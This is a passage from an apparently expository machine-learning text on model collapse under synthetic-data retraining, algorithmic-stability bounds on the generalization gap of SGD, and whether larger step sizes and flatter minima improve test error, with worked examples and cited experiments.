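Suppose half of the real images are of a kind that users are twice as likely to select as the rest. If the model is retrained only on outputs selected from a very large pool, the preferred kind makes up 99.9% of its outputs after ten rounds. If it is retrained on equal amounts of real and selected data, that share settles at 64%, so retraining converges to a distribution that differs from the real one.

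Models also train on one another's outputs. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) assign each model an amplification factor and multiply that factor by the share of the model's synthetic data that comes from each of the other models. The resulting matrix describes how errors spread through the network. If its spectral radius is below 1, the models return to a fixed point after small disturbances. The network can be stable even if one model amplifies errors, as long as the others dampen them enough. For example, if two models train on each other's outputs and their amplification factors are 1.5 and 0.5, the spectral radius is 0.87.

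At the fixed point, the models can be more alike than their real data. For example, if two models estimate means whose real values are 0 and 3, and each gets half of its data from the other model, their estimates converge to 1 and 2. So a stable network can still lose much of its diversity.

Even stable retraining on synthetic data adds no knowledge about the world. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves that if the loss is convex in the parameters, then without fresh real data, no procedure based on synthetic data can beat the best possible use of the original data, even if developers keep all the earlier data.

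Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, determined how much fresh data is enough when nobody can tell real from synthetic examples. Their model fits a normal distribution to all the data accumulated so far, and each new batch mixes real examples with the model's own outputs. The estimates converge to the true distribution exactly when

Σ (real share of the batch) × (batch size)/(total data so far) = ∞.

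Any constant real share above zero satisfies this. If the batches are equal in size, even a share that falls as 1/log t, where t is the round number, is enough, but one that falls as 1/t is not.

The criterion follows from a contraction whose factor changes over time. If the initial dataset and all batches have the same size and the same share c of real data, round t multiplies the error in the mean by 1 − c/(t + 1) on average, before sampling noise is added. SGD on a parabola of curvature c has the same factors when it uses the earlier schedule, with step size 1/k at step k. These factors approach 1, so no single q below 1 bounds them all, but their product still goes to zero.

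With 10% real data per batch, convergence is therefore as slow as in the SGD example with a curvature of 0.1, and about a quarter of the initial error remains after a million rounds. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the estimated mean converges at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is synthetic, and more slowly the further the synthetic share rises above half. Detecting and removing synthetic data can therefore improve a model considerably, even where convergence doesn't require it.

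## Does convergence say anything about errors on new data?

A proof that training converges does not imply that the trained model will predict well. Neural networks can converge to a perfect fit of random labels, and they then do no better than guessing on new images. But if the updates contract, replacing one training example changes the final model only slightly, which limits the gap between the loss on the training data and the loss on new data. Both losses can still be high, and for practical neural networks the known bounds on the gap are too loose to be useful.

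### Three separate questions

For any training run, one can ask whether it converged, whether the training loss is low at the point it reached, and whether the model does well on data it has not seen. The answers can differ, as L2 regularization, the earlier penalty on large weights, shows. Suppose a model with one parameter θ has training data that average 3, and the loss is

f(θ) = ½(θ − 3)² + ½cθ².

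The gradient is zero at θ = 3/(1 + c). With c = 9, the curvature is 10, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 reaches the fixed point in one step. But the fixed point is 0.3, far from 3. The first term of the loss, which measures the fit to the data, is only 19% lower there than at θ = 0.

With more parameters, the penalty also improves the condition number. In the earlier quadratic, it raises the curvatures from 20 and 1 to 29 and 10, which lowers the best contraction factor from 0.905 to 0.487. A stronger penalty therefore makes training converge faster, but to a point that fits the data less well.

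An estimate that fits the training data worse may still predict new data better. If a small sample averages 3, then 0.3 is a bad estimate when the true mean is also 3, but a better estimate than 3 when the true mean is 1. The contraction factor and the training loss are the same in both cases.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in two image collections with a random class and left the networks, optimizer and step-size schedule unchanged. The table shows the percentage of images that each network classified correctly when trained without weight penalties or other regularization.

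| Network and data | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% of the time on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that whatever makes these networks easy to train can't be what makes them generalize.

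The theory of very wide networks leads to the same conclusion. The tangent kernel determines how fast the prediction errors shrink, and it depends on the network and the images but not on the labels, so the step-size limit and the contraction factor are the same for true and random labels.

When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fit all of them, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So the networks learned from the correct labels while memorizing the wrong ones. Even entirely random labels can teach a network something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels first can help a network learn a later task on new images, but can also hurt because the later layers become too specialized.

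Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training and test error simultaneously for every model that a network can represent. This works only if the network cannot fit arbitrary labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the random-label experiments do not contradict this theory, but they show that its condition fails for networks that still generalize well. Later experiments found that test error can fall as a model grows beyond the size at which it first fits the training data perfectly.

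Noisy labels make the problem worse. Suppose even the best possible classifier gets 10% of new examples wrong because their labels are partly random. A model with no training errors then has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its training error and its error on new data, however much data it trains on. Any valid bound on the gap must be at least that large, even if the model is nearly as good as the best classifier.

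Many researchers therefore try to explain error on new data by studying which of the many perfect fits training selects. For linear models, gradient descent from zero is known to converge to the solution with the smallest norm, as in the earlier example, where the solutions satisfied x + y = 2 and the run from (0, 0) reached (1, 1). But a smaller norm does not always mean lower error on new data. Zhang and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to images of handwritten digits and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images halved the error, although the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

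Sterkenburg and colleagues object to such explanations more generally. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model, however one measures it, to good generalization. Calling the selected solution simple therefore doesn't explain why it generalizes well. Another candidate explanation is the flatness of the loss around the solution, which the next section discusses.

### From contraction to a bound on the gap

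The test loss is the expected loss on a new example from the same source as the training data. The generalization gap is the test loss minus the training loss. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff showed in 2002 how algorithmic stability limits this gap. Hardt, Recht and Singer applied the idea to SGD in *Train faster, generalize better* (2015).

A training method is uniformly stable with constant ε if replacing any one example, in any dataset, changes the trained model's expected loss on any example by at most ε. The expected gap between training loss and loss on new data is then also at most ε. If one model is trained on a dataset that includes the example z, and a second on the same dataset with z replaced by a new example z′, their expected losses on z′ differ by at most ε. The second model's loss on z′ has the same expected value as the first model's loss on z, because each model was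 trained on that example. So on average, the first model's loss on the new example z′ is within ε of its loss on the training example z.

To find ε, we run SGD twice from the same starting point, on two datasets of n examples that differ in only one example. Each step uses one randomly drawn example, and both runs draw the same positions in the same order. We assume that every example's loss is μ-strongly convex and L-smooth, that its gradient has norm at most G, and that the step size η is at most 1/L.

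When both runs use the same example, the update multiplies the distance between them by at most 1 − ημ. With probability 1/n they draw the example that differs, and its two gradients can push the runs apart by a further 2ηG. The expected distance δ therefore satisfies

δ′ ≤ (1 − ημ)δ + 2ηG/n.

The contraction and the pushes balance at δ = 2G/(μn). A distance of δ changes the loss on any example by at most Gδ, so the expected gap is at most

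2G²/(μn),

however long training lasts.

If the losses are convex but not strongly convex, the updates are nonexpansive for step sizes up to 2/L. The updates then need not shrink the distance between the two training runs, so the increases caused by the differing example add up, and the bound becomes 2G²/n times the sum of the step sizes.

For non-convex losses, a step can stretch the distance between the two runs by a factor of 1 + ηL, which compounds exponentially if η is constant. Hardt and colleagues therefore require step sizes of at most c/t at step t. They also use the fact that the runs are identical until SGD draws the example that differs, which usually takes many steps. For losses between 0 and 1, their bound after T steps is proportional to T^(cL/(cL+1))/n.

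The table gives the bounds for 50,000 examples and ten passes through the data, or 500,000 steps, with G = 1.

| Loss | Step size | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex, μ = 0.01 | constant, at most 1/L | 0.004 |
| Convex | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Non-convex, L = 1 | 1/t | 0.04 |
| Non-convex, L = 10 | 1/t | 3.6 |

The last bound is useless because the loss never exceeds 1. The third is lower than the second only because its step sizes add up to 13.7 instead of 5,000.

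Even in the best case, the bound can be several times too high. Suppose a model predicts a single number x with loss ½(x − z)², and z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then μ is 1, G is 2, and the bound for 100 examples is 0.08. The exact expected gap after a long run is 0.01.

### A small gap is not a small loss

In that example, no model can have a test loss below 0.5, so a gap of 0.01 doesn't mean the predictions are accurate. In the extreme case, a model that never updates learns nothing, yet it is perfectly stable and its expected gap is zero.

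L2 regularization lies between these extremes. In the example with c = 9, replacing one training point moves the fixed point only a tenth as far as it would without the penalty. The penalty makes the model more stable by making it depend less on the data. A strong enough penalty turns even a non-convex L-smooth loss into a strongly convex one, but the fixed point of the resulting contraction may be a nearly useless model.

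A guarantee for the test loss therefore has to cover the training loss as well. Hardt and colleagues do this for convex losses by adding the bound on the gap to a bound on how far training still is from the lowest training loss. Longer training lowers the second bound but raises the first. Suppose a run starts at distance D from the minimum of the training loss. With the best constant step size, the average of the parameters over T steps has an expected test loss that exceeds the lowest training loss by at most

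(DG/√n) · √((n + 2T)/T).

With D = G = 1 and 50,000 examples, this is 0.0077 after one pass and approaches 0.0063 for very long runs. Achieving this requires a smaller step size when more steps are planned.

*Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) proves that, for convex smooth losses, the sum of the stability bound and the convergence bound cannot fall below a certain level. A very stable method therefore cannot converge too fast.

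### When full batches are less stable than random ones

For convex losses, full-batch gradient descent and SGD have similar stability bounds. *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* (Charles and Papailiopoulos, 2017) gives a non-convex example in which only SGD is stable. The model has one parameter w and predicts (wx)² + wx for input x. Nearly all the training examples have target 1, and half of these have input −1 while the other half have input −½.

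The average loss over these examples has two local minima, near w = −0.70 and w = 1.69, and a local maximum between them at about 0.598. The remaining example tilts the loss near the maximum slightly to the left in one dataset and slightly to the right in the other. If gradient descent starts close enough to the maximum, this example alone determines which minimum it moves toward. The loss on a new example with input −½ and target 1 is about 0.28 at the left minimum and 1.28 at the right one, and this difference does not shrink as n grows.

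With SGD, both runs almost always draw the same example first. At the top of the hump, the two kinds of example have slopes of −0.49 and 0.49, so a first step of size 1 takes w to either 1.08 or 0.11. From either point, both kinds of example push w the same way. If the step size then falls so that the runs can settle, they end up in the same valley unless they first drew the one example that differs, which happens with probability 1/n.

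Charles and Papailiopoulos state the result for full-batch step sizes up to 1, but the curvatures at the bottoms of the two valleys are about 6.6 and 5.5, so gradient descent can settle in both only if the step size is below about 0.3. The starting point also has to lie in an interval whose width is proportional to 1/n, so a random start from a wide range would rarely fall in it. Although SGD is stable here, it enters the worse valley about half the time.

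### Momentum

Hardt and colleagues suspected that momentum might speed up training but harm generalization. Amit Attia and Tomer Koren later proved that the uniform stability of Nesterov's method with full-batch gradients can worsen exponentially with the number of steps, even on a smooth convex loss.

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026) obtain a more favorable result for random batches. They measure stability by the average squared distance between models trained on datasets that differ in one example, instead of the worst case over all datasets. For smooth convex losses, both heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum are stable in this sense. At the same step size η, momentum β loosens the bound on the distance by a factor of order 1/(1 − β)^(3/2), or about 32 for β = 0.9.

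Part of this factor arises because momentum effectively lengthens the steps. In runs of several hundred passes or more, the factor for β = 0.9 falls to about 10. Momentum also multiplies the total effect of each gradient by 10, so dividing η by 10 would offset it. These are upper bounds, so they do not show that momentum harms generalization.

The theorem also requires small steps. For heavy ball with β = 0.9, η can be at most 0.0025/L, about 1,500 times below the full-batch stability limit of 3.8/L. Lei and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the test loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n.

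### Contraction in other metrics

The argument for the gap does not depend on ordinary distance. Kozachkov, Wensing and Slotine (2022), in *Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction*, extended it to the position-dependent metrics M(x) from the section on non-convex losses. They treat the replaced example as a constant disturbance of size at most 2G/n. If gradient flow contracts at rate λ in such a metric, the bound on the gap eventually becomes

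2χG²/(λn),

where χ limits how much the metric distorts ordinary distance. For a strongly convex loss and ordinary distance, χ is 1 and λ is μ, which gives the bound of Hardt and colleagues again.

The metric given earlier for the non-convex loss x₁² + x₂² + x₁²x₂² has a χ of about 2.3 within a distance of 3 from the origin, so the bound is about 2.3 times the bound for ordinary distance at the same rate. Requiring a finite χ also excludes artificial metrics such as the one in which x → 2x is a contraction.

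If the flow is only semi-contracting, the bound grows in proportion to the training time. For a loss with several minima, Kozachkov and colleagues require a region of contraction around one minimum, large enough that training stays inside it even after a training example changes.

For over-parameterized models, whose minima form continuous sets, Charles and Papailiopoulos use the PL inequality instead of contraction. They show that, for any method that converges to a global minimum, removing a training example changes the loss at that example by at most 2G²/(μ(n − 1)) on average, plus a term for incomplete convergence. The published version of the Riemannian paper, *Generalization as Dynamical Robustness* (Kozachkov et al., 2023), relates the PL inequality to contraction of the model's outputs and derives stability bounds for wide networks.

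For squared error averaged over n examples, the tangent kernel gives a μ equal to its smallest eigenvalue divided by n, and this n nearly cancels the factor 1/(n − 1) in the PL bound. That eigenvalue is also no larger than the squared gradient norm of any single prediction. Together, these facts make the bound at least four times the largest loss that any training example reaches in the region considered, so with this choice of μ it can't give a useful limit on the gap.

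### How informative are the bounds for real networks?

Zhang and colleagues point out that uniform stability ignores the labels, since its definition covers every possible dataset. On random labels, the small Inception network's training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by 90 percentage points. If the loss counts classification errors, ε must therefore be at least about 0.9 for this training method. The same ε applies to the true labels, where the gap was only 14 points, so even a better proof of uniform stability could not bring the bound close to the actual gap. Measures of stability that depend on the data avoid this problem, but Zhang and colleagues note that the weakest of them is equivalent to bounding the gap itself and has been difficult to use.

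The non-convex bound also requires step sizes far smaller than those used in practice. In the run at the edge of stability with a step size of 0.01, the sharpness stayed near 200, so L must be at least 200. Keeping cL at 1 then limits the step size to at most 0.005/t. Half a million such steps add up to 0.07, about as much as seven steps of size 0.01. Charles and Papailiopoulos also object that SGD may need exponentially many steps to converge under this schedule.

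Real networks seem to be more stable than the theory guarantees. Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example. The distance between their parameters grew more slowly than linearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allows exponential growth. The gap between training and test error tended to rise and fall with this distance, and halving the step size roughly halved the gap. Stability may well be part of why networks generalize, but the proofs do not yet account for the stability seen in these experiments.

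In practice, developers measure the error on data kept out of training. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a measured accuracy of 85.75% has a standard error of only 0.35 percentage points. Like the stability bounds, this measurement relies on the assumption that new data come from the same source as the old, which fails when a deployed model changes the data it receives.

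## Do larger step sizes lead to better solutions?

A larger step size prevents gradient descent from settling at the sharpest minima. In small networks with one input, this provably limits how rough the learned function can be, which helps when the labels are noisy. But the guarantee weakens rapidly as the number of inputs grows, and in large networks sharpness predicts test error poorly. When researchers compare runs that fit the training data equally well, larger steps help modestly in some settings and not at all in others.

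### Which minima a step size rules out

Near a minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic, so gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, except from a negligible set of starting points. *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018) applies this to models that can fit their data perfectly in many ways. For these models, the step size helps determine which of the fits training can reach.

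Two small image classifiers were trained with full batches until the squared-error loss was below 0.0001. One learned from 1,000 pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST, the other from 1,000 pictures from two CIFAR-10 classes. The table shows the average sharpness at the end of training. Dashes mark step sizes at which training diverged.

| Step size | Limit 2/η | Sharpness, FashionMNIST | Sharpness, CIFAR-10 |
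|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | – |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |

The step size sets only an upper limit on sharpness, and the first FashionMNIST value is below it. But most runs ended close to the limit, although flatter minima also fit the data perfectly. In these experiments, gradient descent therefore tended to stop at about the sharpest minimum that the step size permits, rather than at a flatter one.

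Random batches can also make one of two equally sharp minima unstable. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the loss averages two examples and has two minima, each with an average curvature of 2. Both examples have curvature 2 at the first minimum, while their curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8 at the second. With a step size of 0.7, full-batch gradient descent can converge to either minimum. SGD with a batch size of one multiplies the mean squared distance to the minimum by 0.16 per step near the first but by 1.75 near the second, so it leaves the second.

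This selection requires a minimum with positive curvature. Under cross-entropy, the curvature can fall towards zero late in training, so the limit may not rule out any solutions. Wu and colleagues used squared error for this reason.

### The same function can be sharp or flat

Ruling out sharp minima improves predictions only if sharpness is related to the learned function. Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that solutions with the same predictions can differ greatly in sharpness. Suppose the earlier model with two weights predicts abx for the input x, and its target at x = 1 is 1. As before, every solution satisfies ab = 1 and has sharpness a² + b². The solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) make the same prediction for every input, but their sharpness is 2 and 100.01, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 is stable at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1).

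The same rescaling is possible in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Multiplying all the weights and the bias that feed into a unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change the network's function. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) explain in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* that such rescaling can make the sharpness arbitrarily high, so a network at a sharp minimum does not necessarily predict badly.

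However, rescaling cannot make every function flat. Since (|a| − |b|)² is never negative, a² + b² is at least 2|ab|. If the target were 10 instead of 1, every solution would have a sharpness of at least 20. The lowest sharpness that rescaling can reach depends only on the function, so a step size too large for the flattest version rules out every version of that function.

### Flat networks with one input are smooth

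*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) applies this idea to networks with one input x and one hidden layer of ReLU units. Such a network computes a constant plus a sum of terms v·max(0, wx − b). Each term is zero on one side of the point t = b/w, called a knot, and a straight line with slope vw on the other. The network's function therefore consists of straight pieces, and each unit changes the slope by |vw| at its knot.

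For a perfect fit under squared error, the sharpness is at least the squared length of the average gradient of the predictions. The constant contributes 1 to this squared length. Now take a unit that is active to the right of its knot. Let P be the share of training inputs there, M their average and m = M − t their average distance from the knot. The unit contributes

P²(w²m² + v²(1 + M²)) ≥ 2|vw| · P²m√(1 + M²).

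The inequality is the same one as for a² + b². Rescaling the unit changes the left side but not the right. Let g(t) be the factor P²m√(1 + M²) or its mirror image for units active to the left, whichever is smaller. Adding up all units shows that the sharpness is at least 1 plus twice the sum of the slope changes weighted by g. A stable solution has a sharpness of at most 2/η, so

Σ |slope change at t| · g(t) ≤ 1/η − ½.

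If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, g is about 0.14 at the center. The slope there can change by at most 68 when η is 0.1 and by at most 11 when η is 0.5. But at t = 0.9, where few inputs lie beyond the knot, g is only 0.00017, so the slope can change by as much as 8,700 even when η is 0.5. Outside the range of the data, the slope change is unrestricted.

### Noisy labels

The bound on slope changes matters most when fitting the training data perfectly would give a bad solution. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the bound to solutions with remaining training error by adding a term proportional to the square root of the training loss.

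Suppose n evenly spaced inputs have labels that are pure noise with standard deviation σ. Neighbouring inputs are about 1/n apart, so a function that passes through all the labels needs slopes of about σn. The slope must change by about σn at the majority of inputs, so the total roughness is proportional to σn². Gradient descent can therefore settle at a perfect fit only if the step size is at most of order 1/n², however many units the network has.

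Qiao and colleagues also prove that, away from the edges of the data, the squared distance between a stable solution and the true function shrinks almost as fast as n^(−4/5), the best possible rate for the class of functions they consider. Methods that behave like linear models, including very wide networks with a constant tangent kernel, cannot beat n^(−2/3) in the worst case. The theorem assumes that training reaches a lower loss on the noisy labels than the true function does. This happened in their experiments over a wide range of step sizes, but they do not prove that gradient descent achieves it.

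When the step size is too large, the true function is rougher than the bound allows, so no stable solution can approximate it well. In the experiments, the error fell and then rose as the step size increased, so the step size has to be tuned, like the strength of a smoothness penalty.

### Sensitivity to the inputs under SGD

SGD can restrict the minima further than full-batch gradient descent, because it limits the trace of the Hessian (the sum of all its eigenvalues) rather than only the largest eigenvalue. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that a perfect fit can be linearly stable under SGD only if the trace is at most 2/η.

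A short calculation for batches of one example shows where the bound comes from. Let aᵢ be the gradient of the prediction for example i with respect to the weights. At a perfect fit under squared error, the trace is the average of ‖aᵢ‖². If the error has variance 1 in each of m directions, one step changes the total variance from m to

m − 2η · trace + η² · (average of ‖aᵢ‖⁴).

The average of the fourth powers is at least the square of the trace, so the total grows if the trace exceeds 2/η. Because the linear map that updates the covariance matrix is symmetric, growth in this one case implies that the map has an eigenvalue above 1, which makes the minimum unstable.

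Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, connect the trace to the learned function. A network's first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. Let δ be the gradient of the prediction with respect to the product Wx. The gradient with respect to W then has length ‖δ‖‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to x has length at most ‖W‖‖δ‖, where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. A network whose predictions respond little to small changes in W therefore also responds little to small changes in its inputs, unless W is large or x is small. With the bound on the trace, this gives

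average of ‖∇ₓ prediction‖² ≤ 2‖W‖²/(η · min ‖x‖²).

For η = 0.1, ‖W‖ = 1 and inputs of length at least 1, the right side is 20. Shifting every training input by 0.01 then changes the predictions by at most about 0.045 in root mean square. To bound the error on new data, Ma and Ying also assume that nearly every new input lies close to a training input. This assumption is plausible if the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, but otherwise it can require an enormous dataset.

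### Learning a threshold

A large step can also help a network ignore noise in its inputs. *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs with d coordinates that all contain random noise. One randomly chosen coordinate also contains a signal, and the network must determine whether it is positive or negative. The network applies ReLU units with a shared bias b to all coordinates. With b = 0, much of the noise passes through, while a negative b blocks the smaller noise values.

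Early in training, the loss depends approximately on a product A·g(b). Here A is proportional to the sum of the two output weights, and g(b), unrelated to the earlier weight function, is the average output of a unit that receives only noise. At A = 0 the loss has curvature g(b)²/4 in the direction of A, and the effective step size for A is 2d²η. The stability condition is therefore

ηd²g(b)² < 4.

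At b = 0, g(b)² equals 1/(2π), so the condition becomes η < 8π/d². When η is below this value, the bias in the simplified model stays within order 1/d² of zero. When η is above it, A oscillates, and the oscillations lower the bias until the condition holds, much as oscillations lower the sharpness in self-stabilization.

For d = 200, the critical step size is about 0.00063. At a step size of 0.0025, the condition requires g(b) to be below 0.2, which happens at a bias of about −0.5. In experiments with the actual network, the bias fell and the test accuracy rose as the step size increased. Ahn and colleagues kept the product of step size and number of steps the same across runs, so larger steps did not give a run more training by that measure, but the runs did not necessarily reach the same training loss.

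### Many inputs weaken the guarantee

Here the flatter solution is better because its units respond to fewer inputs. With many input dimensions, having units respond to fewer inputs can let a network fit noise. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two-layer ReLU networks whose inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. A stable solution again has limited roughness, but a unit that becomes active only at distance t from the center, measured along the unit's own direction, counts toward that roughness with a weight of about (1 − t)^(d+2). For t = 0.9, this weight is 0.001 in one dimension and 10⁻¹² in ten.

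In higher dimensions, more of the data also lie far from the center, where the guarantee is weakest. In one dimension, 10% of the inputs are more than 0.9 from the center, compared with 65% in ten dimensions. The number of caps that fit on the sphere without overlapping grows exponentially with d, and a network can have a separate unit for each cap. Such a unit can have large weights and still contribute almost nothing to the sharpness, because few training examples activate it.

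Liang and colleagues use these units to build functions with tall bumps on many separate caps. These functions are hard to learn because data from one cap give no information about the bumps on the others. They prove that any guarantee based on stability alone must allow for a generalization gap of order n^(−2/(d+1)). At this rate, halving the gap in 20 dimensions takes about 1,450 times as much data. For solutions that minimize the loss plus a penalty on large weights, the gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, so 16 times as much data is enough to halve it in any dimension.

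Their experiments show the same pattern. They trained a network on 512 noisy examples of a linear function in ten dimensions, with a step size of 0.9 and noise of variance 1. Each unit ended up active on at most 10% of the data. The mean squared error was 1.105, about the error a network would have against the true function if it reproduced the noise. With a step size of 0.01 and a weight penalty, the error was 0.055. A large step size is therefore no substitute for a weight penalty here, but the comparison doesn't show that small steps are better, because it changes both settings at once.

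Real images are not spread evenly over a ball, and the theorem covers only two-layer networks, so it does not imply that large steps will fail on ordinary data. But a general argument that flatness leads to good predictions needs assumptions about the data. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* reaches a similar conclusion: flatness provably implies good predictions for some two-layer ReLU networks, but for others, some of the flattest solutions predict badly, and algorithms that minimize sharpness may or may not avoid them.

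### Does sharpness predict test error in large networks?

Adaptive sharpness avoids the rescaling problem by measuring how much the loss rises when each weight changes in proportion to its own size. In the model that predicts abx, it is the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) computed adaptive sharpness for 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet. Its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative, so if anything the sharper models did better. On test images from other sources, sharper models had lower error in several comparisons.

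Across their experiments, sharpness depended more consistently on training settings such as the step size, and larger steps could accompany either better or worse predictions. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) compares 240 solutions for an image network and also finds that larger steps typically lead to flatter minima. But networks trained with regularization, which is meant to improve predictions on new data, ended at sharper minima than those trained without it.

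These correlations show that sharpness is not a reliable general measure of quality. But the models differ in several ways, so the correlations can't isolate the effect of changing only the step size.

### Changing the step size at equal training loss

A small step size may give worse test results simply because training has not progressed as far. For example, *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports test accuracies on handwritten digits of 96.8%, 98.5% and 97.7% for step sizes of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.1. It compares one run per step size after the final pass through the data, so accuracy may be lower at 0.001 than at 0.05 partly because training was unfinished.

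Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by training every network to a loss below 0.0001. They first found a minimum with full batches and a step size of 0.1, then continued training from it with other settings. They did this with the original clothing pictures and again with 200 randomly labeled pictures added. The table gives the final test accuracy in percent.

| Continued with | Original labels | 200 random labels added |
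|---|---|---|
| Starting minimum | 80.04 | 71.44 |
| Full batch, step size 0.3 | 80.26 | 72.69 |
| Full batch, step size 0.5 | 80.39 | 72.52 |
| Batches of 4, step size 0.1 | 80.40 | 72.42 |
| Batches of 100, step size 0.1 | – | 70.90 |

With the original labels, larger full-batch steps improve accuracy by at most 0.35 points, which is less than the standard error of a single accuracy measured on 10,000 test images. With random labels added, the gains exceed one point, as expected if larger steps rule out some fits to noise. Longer training alone does not explain the gains, because the run with batches of 100 did not leave the starting minimum and its accuracy did not improve. The experiment is small, however, and with noisy labels the larger of the two full-batch step sizes did not do better than the smaller one.

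Kaur and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 until it classified 99% of its training images correctly, and averaged five runs per setting. With batches of 100, larger steps lowered the sharpness and raised the test accuracy. With batches of 5,000, they still lowered the sharpness, but the accuracy stopped improving beyond some step size. Raising the step size and the batch size together in the small-batch range lowered the sharpness but left the accuracy the same. Much of the benefit of larger steps in this network may therefore come from batch noise, whose effect grows with the ratio of step size to batch size.

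The largest step size at which training still converges does not necessarily give the best solution. *Flatland* (2026) finds that gradient descent with steps this large often reaches regions with the lowest possible sharpness, but that runs through slightly sharper valleys reduced the training loss efficiently and achieved better test accuracy. The effect of large steps may also depend on how the new data differ from the training data. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) argues that large steps harm predictions on inputs of unfamiliar length.

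The evidence suggests that raising a very small step size excludes some sharp solutions, and can improve predictions when those solutions fit noise or when larger steps let the network learn useful features. It does not support choosing the largest stable step size, or choosing between two trained networks by their sharpness.
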